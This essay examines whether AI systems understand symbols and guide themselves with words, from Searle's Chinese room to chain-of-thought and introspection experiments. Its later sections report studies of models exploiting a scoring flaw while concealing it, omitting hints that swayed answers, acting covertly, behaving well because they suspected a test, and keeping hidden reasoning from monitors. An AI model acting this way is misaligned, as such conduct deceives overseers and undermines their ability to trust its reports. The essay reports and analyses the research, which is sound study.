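In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) disputed some researchers' claim that certain programs literally understood stories. One such program, by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, answered questions about stories. In one story, a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying. The program contained general information about restaurants, so it could answer that he had not eaten the hamburger, although the story did not say so. Searle tested the claim by imagining doing the program's work himself.

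1. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are squiggles to him.
2. People outside pass him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to the first batch by their shapes.
3. They pass him a third batch, with more English rules for choosing which characters to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and questions. They call his rules the program and the characters he hands back answers.
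5. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's.

Searle also answers questions about stories in English. From outside, both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese ones. Since he has everything a program could give a computer, he concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. A program has rules for arranging symbols but nothing that gives them meaning, or, in his words, "only a syntax but no semantics". He did not deny that machines could think, because he counted brains as machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his wider target as functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of.

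If Searle is right, a machine could leave itself notes and act on them without understanding them. Suppose the rules make him write the Chinese for "no coffee after four". Later, a question about an espresso arrives, and the rules make him consult the note and hand back the Chinese for "no". The note guided his answer, but he has no idea that it concerns coffee.

The "systems reply" is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Searle also considered the suggestion that the man would now contain a second subsystem that did understand Chinese, and replied that this subsystem would know only which squiggle follows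 which. He added that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, a stomach might understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

The memorising argument is weaker than Searle thought. Much happens in a person's brain without his knowledge, so the man's failure to notice any understanding of Chinese does not prove that he has none. But Searle was right that good answers alone were a poor reason to believe that he understood. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) concludes that anyone who says a symbol-manipulating system understands now has to explain how. It also points out that the man already understands his instructions and knows that Chinese is a language. A computer's processor does neither, so the man is a strange stand-in for it.

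Another reply puts the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle said that this concedes his point, because it adds causal connections with the world to the handling of symbols. He also thought that these connections would not produce understanding. Some of the characters he received might come from the camera, and some that he handed out might move the robot's legs, but he would still only be matching shapes.

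### A dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave more weight to connections with the world. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each character she looks up is defined by other characters, so she never reaches anything she understands. Harnad thought this would be difficult if Chinese were her second language, though she could draw on her first language and her knowledge of the world, as cryptologists do when they decipher ancient languages. He thought it would be impossible if Chinese were to be her first language, and he compared a purely symbolic program to a learner in that position. People can interpret such a program's symbols, but the meaning then comes from the people, as it does with the words in a book.

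Harnad proposed grounding some words in perception. A system could learn which visual features distinguish horses from donkeys and attach the name "horse" to whatever has them. Once it had done the same for "stripes", it could learn "zebra" from a description. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) states more generally that the regress disappears if enough of the defining words are grounded. A learner could therefore get most of her vocabulary from text. This regress resembles the regress about rules, which ended in trained ways of acting.

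*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad's problem was narrower than Searle's. Harnad's problem applied only to programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he hoped that neural networks would supply the missing connection to perception. Searle's argument also applies to neural networks.

### Learning to predict the next word

A language model is a neural network, which consists largely of adjustable numbers called weights. It turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights, and gives every possible next word or piece of a word a score. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

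probability of a word = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all the words

Take the text "The kettle has boiled, so she makes the", and suppose for simplicity that only three words could come next. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Next word | Score | e^(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2 | 7.39 | 67% |
| coffee | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |
| bed | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |

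If the training text continues with "coffee", the model's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word, which is about 1.4. The error would be zero if the model had given "coffee" a probability of 1. The training software works out how each weight contributed to the error, then changes each weight slightly to make "coffee" more likely in this position. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. To write, the model picks a likely word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings and tasks whose results software can check. Many models also learn from images.

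A language model is very different from Schank's program because nobody has to write a rule that connects kettles with tea. Searle's argument still applies to it, since a person with enough time could do all the model's multiplication by hand without learning what the text was about.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. Because these intents concern things outside language, a system trained only on text gets the expressions without the intents it would have to connect them to.

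Bender and Koller illustrated this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and pretends to be B, which works for small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has never encountered a coconut or a rope, replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that in similar conversations. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller sent it a similar plea.

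Unlike Searle's man, who is never found out, the octopus eventually fails. Bender and Koller were therefore predicting behaviour as well as making a claim about meaning. They thought that more text would not help, because people constantly find new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That prediction has not held up well. Current models give usable advice about bears and sticks, and about combinations of objects that nobody has written about before.

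However, current models have usually learned from more than text. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning from photographs, records of successful interaction, or programs paired with tests. Their defenders can therefore say that today's models do not refute the argument, which concerns systems that learn only from text. But then the argument also gives no reason to think that today's models lack meaning.

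### Three answers to the octopus

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning depends mainly on reference. People understand "postage stamp" well enough to recognise stamps made of clear glass or stamps too small to see. Piantadosi and Hill attribute this to the concept's role among other concepts: someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. A model could learn such roles from text because human thought produced the text, much as an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. On this view, the octopus knows some of what "coconut" means without knowing what a coconut looks like.

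They cite evidence that a model trained on text can recover much of the structure of colour space, meaning which colours resemble each other. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews findings that researchers can map a language model's representations of words onto a vision model's representations of images accurately enough to retrieve the right visual concept. Such results undermine the premise that text carries too little information about what words stand for, but they do not make perception unnecessary. An octopus with a perfect map of how words are related would still need to learn what a few of them refer to, for instance by seeing a coconut labelled with its name. It might need very few such examples, which fits Harnad's idea of a small grounded vocabulary.

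Knowing which words are similar is also not enough for a conceptual role. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the theory traditionally requires sensitivity to inference as well. A model that places "espresso" near "coffee" must also conclude that the slip by the kettle rules out the espresso, which current models do easily. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) still maintains that even "and" is empty when a model produces it, because the model lacks the intentions that would give the word meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) traces part of the disagreement to the word "meaning". If it covers only reference, representations learned from text seem to lack it. But it may also include what the logician Gottlob Frege called sense, which models could have. "Morning star" and "evening star" differ in sense, although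 both refer to Venus.

Reference may be easier to achieve than either side assumed. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete. The sentence is false, because it was Gödel who proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he still says something false about Peano, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same letters in sand would not be saying anything. A language model trained on the sentence also got the name from people who used it to refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that the model belongs to those people's linguistic community, but they find the usual reasons for excluding it weak.

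Their argument is about whether a model's words refer to anything, and they leave aside whether the model itself does. This limits what the argument can show about understanding. If a visitor who cannot read copies out "no coffee after four", the word "coffee" on his slip presumably still refers to coffee. A machine's words could likewise get their reference from people even if the machine understood nothing.

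Evidence about what happens inside models is more relevant to understanding. In one study cited in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could then read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to correspond to a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position. It had evidently built a model of the board from the moves and was using it to predict the next move.

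Othello is much simpler than the world. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) cites other work in which language models proved unreliable at simulating the world, and argues that they model people's collective descriptions of it more than the world itself. Still, the Othello result is evidence against the view that a text predictor can learn only which words tend to follow which. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the octopus argument is most persuasive if a system can represent things only through causal contact with them. The Othello model uses an internal board that matches the real one, which suggests that such a match could also let a system represent things.

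None of this affects Bender and Koller's premise that meaning requires communicative intent, because that is part of their definition of meaning. It also doesn't affect Searle's premise that manipulating shapes can never amount to understanding. He granted the machine perfect performance from the start, and he would say the man in the room could also keep a record of an Othello board in characters he could not read.

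### Changing what a symbol means

In *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues take a symbol to be something that has a meaning for someone by convention, and they ask how a system deals with such conventions. They describe five abilities that each come in degrees, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict on whether a system understands symbols.

| Ability | What it involves | Their view of language models in 2021 |
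|---|---|---|
| Receptive | Learning existing and new conventions | Good; models could use a new verb after reading its definition |
| Constructive | Forming new conventions | Some success when prompted, but little sign of doing it to reach a goal |
| Embedded | Treating each symbol as part of a wider system | Partial, and without a human-like setting |
| Malleable | Changing a symbol's meaning on purpose | Sensitive to context, but no deliberate changes |
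| Meaningful | Reasoning with meanings, and understanding one's own reasoning as meaningful | Some evidence of the former, little of the latter |

Malleability requires the most insight into what a symbol is. Suppose the woman with the slip discovers that decaf does her no harm but cola keeps her awake. She decides that "coffee" on her slips will now mean anything with caffeine in it. She can do this because she knows that the word's meaning is a convention she is free to change.

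A current model told the new meaning will apply the slip to cola and allow the decaf. This shows only receptiveness, because someone else changed the meaning. Models also suggest better definitions when people ask for help with a badly worded rule, but in those cases the person supplies the purpose. A better test would be to give a model a long task in which an ambiguous term keeps causing mistakes, without pointing this out, and see whether the model redefines the term and keeps to the new definition.

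In newer work on forming conventions, Ashery and colleagues had pairs of language models play a game in which both succeeded if they chose the same name for something. Groups of models settled on shared names, although each model knew only about its own recent games. The experimenters had supplied the list of names, however, so the models agreed on symbols without inventing any. In 2021, Santoro and colleagues wrote that designers had to arrange carefully for a model to rework its own output. That part of their assessment of reasoning is out of date because current models do this routinely, though the text a model writes along the way may not correctly describe its reasoning.

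### Two accounts from 2026

The computer scientist Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, doubts that any list of abilities could settle whether a model understands. He starts from Wittgenstein's language games, shared activities such as giving orders or telling jokes, in which people's words have a use and others can judge them right or wrong. He argues that when a person talks with a language model, only the person judges whether the output is correct, and only people are accountable for what follows. In his view, the output counts as a statement or a reason only if somebody treats it as one. If a chatbot gives the wrong time for a train, the traveller who believed it misses the train, but the chatbot has broken no commitment.

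Fenoglio holds that better models would not change this, even if they represented the world in detail or reported accurately on their own states. In his view, a rule-follower must belong to a practice in which others can challenge and sanction it. He writes, "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion", but leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

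This is a sensible account of responsibility, since a company should not be able to blame its chatbot, but it is less convincing as an account of understanding. When the small girl was learning the word "hot", her father did all the judging too. The best evidence that she had begun to follow a rule was that she corrected herself, which is behaviour. Fenoglio could answer that the girl's family holds her to what she says and nobody does the same to a model. But then her understanding would depend on how her family treats her. It seems more natural to say that they treat her this way because she has started to understand.

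Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, relies on Vygotsky's view that speech and thought have separate roots and merge during childhood. ("ZPD" stands for the zone of proximal development, in which a child can do with an adult's help what it could not do alone.) Wallis thinks that language models are still at the stage before the merger, using words to affect people but not to represent things. In 2024, Google's search engine recommended putting glue on pizza. On Wallis's reading, the system had learned from text the practice of convincing people, but not the practice of making pizza.

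Wallis compares this with a toddler, Amara, who says "duck" when her grandfather wakes her. She may not be referring to ducks, since she may only associate the sound with her grandfather and excitement. Her grandfather takes it as a request, and they go to the pond. Over many such exchanges, she learns first that the sound leads to a trip and later that it stands for the birds. Wallis suggests that models, too, would have to learn to represent things by interacting with people.

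Wallis's account has the advantage of being testable, and some evidence counts against it. He argues that a model playing chess merely continues a performance, and that it cannot identify the pieces from the moves "Nf3 Nc6". But the Othello model computed the board position from the moves alone. Wallis also takes both chess moves to be made by the same knight, when in the opening he quotes the first is White's and the second is Black's. Moreover, a symbol can produce an effect and still represent something. Wallis borrows Wittgenstein's example of a bricklayer who calls "Brick!" to get his labourer to fetch one. The labourer can obey this order only if he knows which things are bricks.

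### What Mead would require

Mead would have agreed with both men that meaning begins in dealings with others, but he also required the speaker to take the listener's response into his own conduct. The octopus partly does this if it chooses messages by predicting A's reply. However, Mead was thinking of actions as well as words. Someone who asks for a chair is himself ready to fetch it, whereas the octopus could not begin to fetch a coconut. A language model that operates a computer comes closer to meeting this requirement, because it can ask a colleague to delete a file and also delete the file itself.

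A model also takes in its own words the same way it takes in other people's, but so does Mead's parrot. More importantly, the model has learned from both sides of countless conversations and can predict how a listener would reply. But it might not use this ability when choosing its words. Training on people's ratings makes listeners' reactions affect what a model says, but only by strengthening whatever worked before, as food strengthens a rat's lever-pressing.

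An experimenter could ask a model to write the coffee note for two housemates, one of whom works nights and would take "four" to mean four in the morning. If the model wrote "4 p.m." for her and "four" for the other, it might be anticipating her response, or it might just have learned to give exact times to night workers. To tell which, the experimenter could look inside the model for a representation of how the reader will take the note, and alter it as Li and colleagues altered a model's representation of an Othello board. If the wording changed to match, the expected response would be controlling what the model wrote. That would come close to meeting Mead's definition of a significant symbol, even if the model had no experience of coffee. Searle would still deny that the model understood the note, but Mead's definition does not require what Searle means by understanding.

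## Whether machines direct themselves with words, from 1991

To use words reflexively, a machine must guide its own next act with them, not just choose them by anticipating a reader's response. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested how people might have come to guide themselves with words and why it would help them. Engineers have since built machines that work roughly as he described, and language models now write long notes for their own use. Machines are convenient for testing whether words guide action, because an experimenter can alter a machine's words mid-task and see whether it acts differently.

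### Asking when nobody is there

Dennett imagined early speakers who often asked one another for information and were used to answering. One day one of them asks a question when nobody else is around, hears himself ask it, and answers out of habit. The answer was already in his brain, but the part that needed it was poorly connected to the part that held it. Real Sciences' *Evolution of consciousness* recounts that Dennett pictured a wire running from the mouth to the ears. Skinner's speaker, who recites the alphabet until a forgotten name comes back to him, sends himself a message by the same route.

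Mind Matters' *Did the Human Mind Originate in Telling Ourselves Stories?* (2020) objects that this account is circular, because people who ask questions already have language and abstract ideas, which are part of what needs explaining. The objection is fair if the account is meant to explain where minds came from. It is weaker against the narrower claim about connections in the brain, which assumes only that people could already question and answer one another.

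Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, asked his audience to imagine a man climbing a rope with a plastic dustbin over his head. They could do it easily because he had suggested it in words, and he thought people often give themselves such suggestions. He wondered whether a chimpanzee familiar with men, ropes and dustbins could get itself to combine them in this way, and said nobody knew.

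Dennett thought some foresight needs no words. He described a tower of creatures that find good actions in different ways. "Skinnerian" creatures try things out and repeat what works. "Popperian" creatures first test an action in an inner model of the world, so that a bad idea can fail without killing them. "Gregorian" creatures also use tools designed by others, including words. Since Popperian creatures can already look ahead, Dennett held something like the instrumental version of the claim for planning. But he also thought it very likely that a creature without language could not have had any of the thoughts in his lecture up to that point.

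### Machines that hear themselves

The computer scientist Luc Steels built something like Dennett's wire. His *Language Re-Entrance and the 'Inner Voice'* (2003) describes pairs of robotic heads that watched simple scenes and tried to tell each other about them. They developed a shared vocabulary fairly quickly, but grammar was much harder. Steels reports a breakthrough when the agents began to run their own sentences through the system they used to understand others.

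For example, an agent with no grammar might say "push red block green block". If a red block has pushed a green one and a green block has also pushed a red one, the listener cannot tell which event the speaker means. When communication fails, the speaker interprets its own sentence, finds two readings, and adds a marker to show which block did the pushing. The listener works out what the marker is for, and in time the whole population uses it.

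Mead required a speaker to be affected by its own words as a listener would be. These agents meet part of that requirement, but their own words change only their next sentence, not any other kind of act. Steels believed that listening to oneself was necessary for developing grammar, but his simulations show only that it was enough once he had programmed in the other abilities. He left open whether such a machine could ever have experiences.

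In *Scaffolding Cognition with Words*, Clowes and Morse tested whether a machine's own words could help it act. Their simulated agents had to find shapes on a screen and carry them to the top, bottom, left or right. An intermittent signal gave each agent the direction. A genetic algorithm evolved the agents over many generations by copying the most successful ones with small random changes. Every agent could produce five "words", but only some could hear their own, through the same inputs that received the signal.

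| Group | Could the agent hear its own words? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loop always on | Yes | High scores after far fewer generations than the control group, usually in three or four directions |
| Loop with a switch | When it turned the loop on | Much the same, after a slightly later start |
| Control | No | No reliably high performance |
| Control with extra memory | No | Only slightly better than the ordinary control group |

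The agents in the last group had more memory than those that heard themselves, and still did worse. This suggests that the loop did not help just by giving an agent somewhere to store information. It seems to have mattered that an agent's own word reached it by the same route as a command, so that it could use a response it had already acquired.

The agents with a switch mostly kept the loop off in early generations and on in later ones. Clowes and Morse suppose that an agent's words were only noise until it had learned to respond to the commands. This fits the conclusion philosophers drew from the regress about rules, that some competence has to come before self-instruction. But an agent that can tell itself only which way to go may respond to the word as a trigger, as Luria thought the youngest children he studied did. The experiment therefore supports the instrumental version for a very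 simple kind of symbol.

Other engineers have given machines whole sentences to say to themselves. The dialogue system in *Introducing Brain-like Concepts to Embodied Hand-crafted Dialog Management System* (2024) can ask itself "What time is it?" as a user would, and use the answer. Its designers say this is not fundamentally different from calling an internal function. They value self-questioning mainly because anyone who reads the system's records can follow what happened.

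Arianna Pipitone and Antonio Chella gave a robot an inner voice that people could hear. In an experiment they published in 2021, the robot laid a table according to rules of etiquette. When someone asked it to put a napkin in the wrong place, it reasoned aloud about the conflict, asked the person to confirm the request, and then complied. They reported that the robot completed more tasks when it talked to itself. *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (2021) describes the mechanism as a rehearsal loop, in which the robot hears what it has said, bringing further concepts into its working memory.

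The robot's remarks made its behavior much easier to understand, but a program could have silently checked the napkin against the rules. As with Vygotsky's boy and his broken pencil, a relevant remark before an act does not show that the act depended on it. The evolved agents are better evidence because their designers compared them with agents that could not hear themselves.

### Text that the next step reads

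Language models write far more to themselves than these machines did. Suppose somebody asks a model how long 14 boxes of 24 coffee filters will last a café that uses 56 filters a day. The model first writes "14 × 24 = 336". It then processes the question again together with that line and writes "336 ÷ 56 = 6". Without the first line, it would have to get from the question to the answer in a single pass through its network.

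In a chain of thought, a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The model carries over some intermediate results from earlier words to save time, but it could recompute all of them from the text, so the text is the only lasting record of the words it has selected. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that large models solved many more arithmetic problems when the prompt included examples with the steps written out. Developers now also train models by rewarding chains that end in correct answers. The models first learn from words that people wrote for one another and then adapt them to their own use, which resembles the order Vygotsky proposed for children.

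An experimenter can also test the written line's effect directly by changing 336 to 392 before the model continues. If the model then answers 7, the altered number has determined the answer. If it still answers 6, it may have corrected the mistake or reached the answer without using the line. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran tests of this kind. They inserted mistakes into chains of thought, cut chains short or replaced them with rows of dots. The answers depended on the written steps much more in some tasks than in others. The dots, a control much like foot-tapping in Emerson and Miyake's experiment, did not improve accuracy, so the chains were not helping merely by giving the models more time.

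When changing a line in a model's chain of thought changes the answer in the appropriate way, the model seems to be using a symbol reflexively. It wrote "336", it can use that number as arithmetic requires, and the line guides its next step as it would guide a person who took over the problem. Whether the model understands the line in some richer sense is the question that divided Searle from his critics. Other lines may have no effect on what follows, and those do not meet the definition even if they read like thinking.

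Notes can also help a model over a longer conversation. In *MIRROR*, Hsing (2025) tested a system that, after each reply, writes notes about the user's goals, the reasoning so far and the facts to remember. It then condenses them into a short first-person account, which it consults before the next reply. In one example, a user mentions having post-traumatic stress disorder related to avalanches, talks about other things, and then asks about a skiing trip in the Alps. Because of its notes, the system considers the avalanches again. Across seven models and 337 conversations of this kind, the success rate rose from 69 to 84 per cent.

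The condensed account helped all seven models even without the separate notes, and one model did better with the account alone. This supports the view that reminders help machines as they help people. Hsing also connects the design to inner speech in people, but the predictions confirmed in *MIRROR* are about combining information and coping with distraction. The results do not show that a reminder has to say "I". Writing "the user fears avalanches" at the top of each page might work as well.

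### Saying one thing and doing another

Luria's younger children could say "don't squeeze" and squeeze anyway. In 2025 Thomas Schmied and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, found a similar gap in a language model. It had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. A player who always picks the machine that has paid best so far may never discover a better one. One well-known strategy therefore adds a bonus for uncertainty to each machine's average:

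score = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* ÷ *n*)

Here *t* is the total number of plays so far and *n* is the number of times the player has tried that machine. Suppose that after 20 plays, one machine has paid an average of 0.6 over 16 plays and another has paid an average of 0.5 over 4. Their scores are about 1.21 and 1.72, so the player should try the second machine, even though the first has a higher average.

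Schmied and colleagues had Gemma 2, a model with 27 billion weights, write out such a strategy, calculate the scores and then choose. Its written reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time, but in those cases it made the best choice only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it picked the option that had given the highest rewards so far. Training it with rewards on its own written reasoning narrowed the gap between its reasoning and its choices.

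This is strong evidence that a machine can state a correct instruction to itself without that instruction controlling what it does. The evidence doesn't cover every machine, since Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current models. Training also narrowed the gap, which suggests that a model can learn to direct itself with its own words, as Luria thought children do.

A model may also act on something it leaves out of its reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In another experiment, models learned to get rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They did so on more than 99 per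 cent of problems, but in most of the test settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

The written reasoning was therefore an unreliable account of what settled the answers. It may still have had an effect, just as a person can leave out the real reason for a decision and still rely on the sums on her notepad. Later in 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the hidden part of a task hard enough that models needed to write out their working to do it. The models then struggled to keep that part out of their reasoning without a good deal of help. Evidently, a chain of thought reveals more when the model needs it to do the task.

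Designers can also build a machine so that its words must affect its acts. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, trained agents to imitate people in robot tasks and in *Overcooked*, a cooperative kitchen game. Most imitation programs go straight from a situation to an action. These agents first generate a piece of inner speech and then choose an action that suits both the situation and the speech. The probability of an action is therefore an average over the things the agent might say to itself:

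P(action | situation) = Σ P(action | situation, speech) × P(speech | situation)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent in the kitchen tells itself to fetch onions 60 per cent of the time and to serve soup 40 per cent of the time. If it goes left nine times in ten after the first instruction and one time in ten after the second, it goes left 58 per cent of the time overall. One agent can therefore learn from people who play differently, and act differently in the same kitchen depending on what it tells itself. Trivedi and colleagues report that this method produced more varied and more human-like behaviour than other imitation methods, and better cooperation in the game.

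A designer can also type in a description of the desired behaviour, and the agent will act on it. The designer's instructions and the agent's own enter at the same point, so the agent comes close to guiding itself as it would guide another. But inside the agent, the speech is a compressed numerical code that keeps some of the sentence's meaning, though no other agent or person could read it as a sentence.

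### Planning before the words appear

Game-playing programs make it implausible that planning consists in talking to oneself. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, discuss AlphaZero, a program that became a champion-level chess and Go player by playing against itself. It chooses a move by examining positions that could follow and estimating how good they are. By the definition used here, this is planning without language, though in a very narrow setting.

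Language models can plan in this sense too. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, patterns of activity inside it represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings, and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". So the representation of a later word influenced the choice of earlier ones.

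Someone who holds the constitutive version might say that the hidden "rabbit" is itself inner speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* describes it as a mental phenomenon tied to a natural language and often available to introspection. The "rabbit" pattern is tied to an English word, but the experiment did not show that the model could report it. The model also had not addressed the pattern to itself, as it does when it writes a note and reads it back. If any internal state that stands for a word counts as talking to oneself, the constitutive claim loses most of its content.

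In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues, working partly at Meta, tested more directly whether the steps of a plan have to be in words. They trained a small model to feed its internal activity back into itself instead of writing out its reasoning. On a puzzle that required searching a network of connected facts, it got 97 per cent right, compared with 77.5 per cent for a version that wrote out its steps. On school arithmetic it got only 34 per cent, compared with 43 for the writing version. Writing seems to commit a model to one path at a time, which is a disadvantage when it has to search.

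However, the model's trainers began with written reasoning and replaced the steps one by one. When they left out this preparation, the model did much worse. Its ability to work without written steps is evidence against the constitutive version, but its need for the preparation gives some support to a developmental version for this kind of machine. AlphaZero doesn't support the developmental version, because it never had words at any stage.

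Written reasoning nevertheless helps language models a great deal with formal planning problems. In Blocksworld, a standard test, a planner must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues reported in 2024 that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6 per cent of their problems, while o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length in writing, solved 97.8 per cent. When they disguised the same problems by giving the actions and conditions unrelated names, the ordinary models solved less than 5 per cent and o1-preview solved 52.8 per cent.

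Results had improved by late 2025, when Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a conventional planning program. Disguising the names in the problems still made GPT-5 perform worse, though by less than earlier research had suggested. Disguised names don't affect a conventional planner, which uses names only as labels. The language models apparently got some help from the usual meanings of words like "stack", as a person would.

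Models also carry out much longer tasks than these. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, which is about as far as METR's tasks can reliably measure. On tasks of that length, an agent usually keeps notes of what it has done and what remains. The estimate does not show how much those notes contribute. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without its notes, giving it equal time and equal access to the files it was working on.

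### Written rules

Developers increasingly try to control models by teaching them rules in words. In "deliberative alignment", a method OpenAI published in December 2024, a model first produces answers with a written policy in its prompt. A second model picks out the answers that apply the policy well. The first model then learns from those answers with the policy removed, so it has to recall the relevant rule and reason about how it applies. Further training rewards answers that comply.

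This looks more like rule-following than earlier training did, because the rule appears in the reasoning and can influence the answer. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried the method with rules against covertly withholding or distorting information. Covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent of tests for the model o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and this accounted for part of the improvement. In some of the remaining failures, a model cited the rules incorrectly to justify breaking them.

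If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, it conforms to the rule for a reason other than the rule itself, like the man who avoids late coffee because he dislikes it. The model that misquotes a rule shows that a model must apply the words correctly as well as have them.

An instruction to stay within the scope of an authorised task raises the same difficulty. It is easy to repeat but calls for judgement in every new case. An agent with permission to fix a program, for instance, has to decide whether the permission covers changing a password that blocks the repair.

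An agent that judges such a case wrongly may still understand the rule, since people also break rules they understand. A more informative test would be to observe what a model does after a breach that nobody has noticed and that has had no bad consequences for it. If the model regularly identified such breaches, undid them and took more care in similar cases, it would be treating its own acts as mistakes. Even then, an experimenter would have to check that training had not simply rewarded confessions.

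### What a model can report about itself

To follow rules in that way, a model would have to keep track of what it has done. To have reflective awareness, it would also have to be aware of its acts or thoughts as its own. A model can talk about itself fluently whether or not it has this awareness, because it has learned from an enormous number of people who talk about themselves.

The researchers who studied the couplet also found an example of the problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one of which estimated the size of the answer while the other worked out its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, its answer described the standard school method of carrying the one, which it had not used.

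In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published experiments that tried to separate real self-monitoring from such stock descriptions. He recorded a model's pattern of activity for a word, inserted that pattern while the model was doing something else, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one. In the successful trials, it mentioned something unusual before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept, so it was not inferring the injection from its own words.

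In another experiment, Lindsey placed an irrelevant word in the model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to write the word. It usually called the word an accident. But if he had inserted the matching concept into its earlier activity, it more often accepted the word and made up a reason for it. Its reply therefore depended on a trace of its earlier internal state as well as on the text. A person who finds a strange note in her own handwriting also tries to remember whether she meant to write it, but people are usually better at noticing what is on their minds than the model, which failed to notice inserted concepts four times out of five.

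Researchers disagree about whether to call such abilities introspection. Fenoglio notes that some require only reliable self-modelling, while others require a causal link between a state and the report of it. A third group requires access that an outsider would not have. In 2025 Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan discussed a model that judged whether its "temperature" was high or low from a sentence it had just written. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks words. They counted the judgement as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting had caused the report. Siyuan Song and colleagues replied that another model could judge the temperature equally well from the same sentence. On their view, a model introspects only if it knows something about itself that others could not learn as easily.

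Felix Binder and colleagues found some evidence of privileged access in 2024, when a model predicted its own answers to simple questions better than a second model trained on records of those answers. Lindsey's results also suggest such access, since nobody could have seen the injected pattern in the model's text. But privileged access does not amount to reflective awareness. Hampton's monkeys, too, may have had information about their memories that an observer lacked, without thinking of the memories as their own.

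*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) raises this objection against the injection experiments in particular. A simple detector might register an abnormality and connect it with a phrase the model learned from people, without representing the abnormal state as its own. The paper proposes studying agents that have never learned any human vocabulary about minds. Such agents develop their own signals, and the test is whether a sender compares the public result of its signal with what it intended and acts on the difference.

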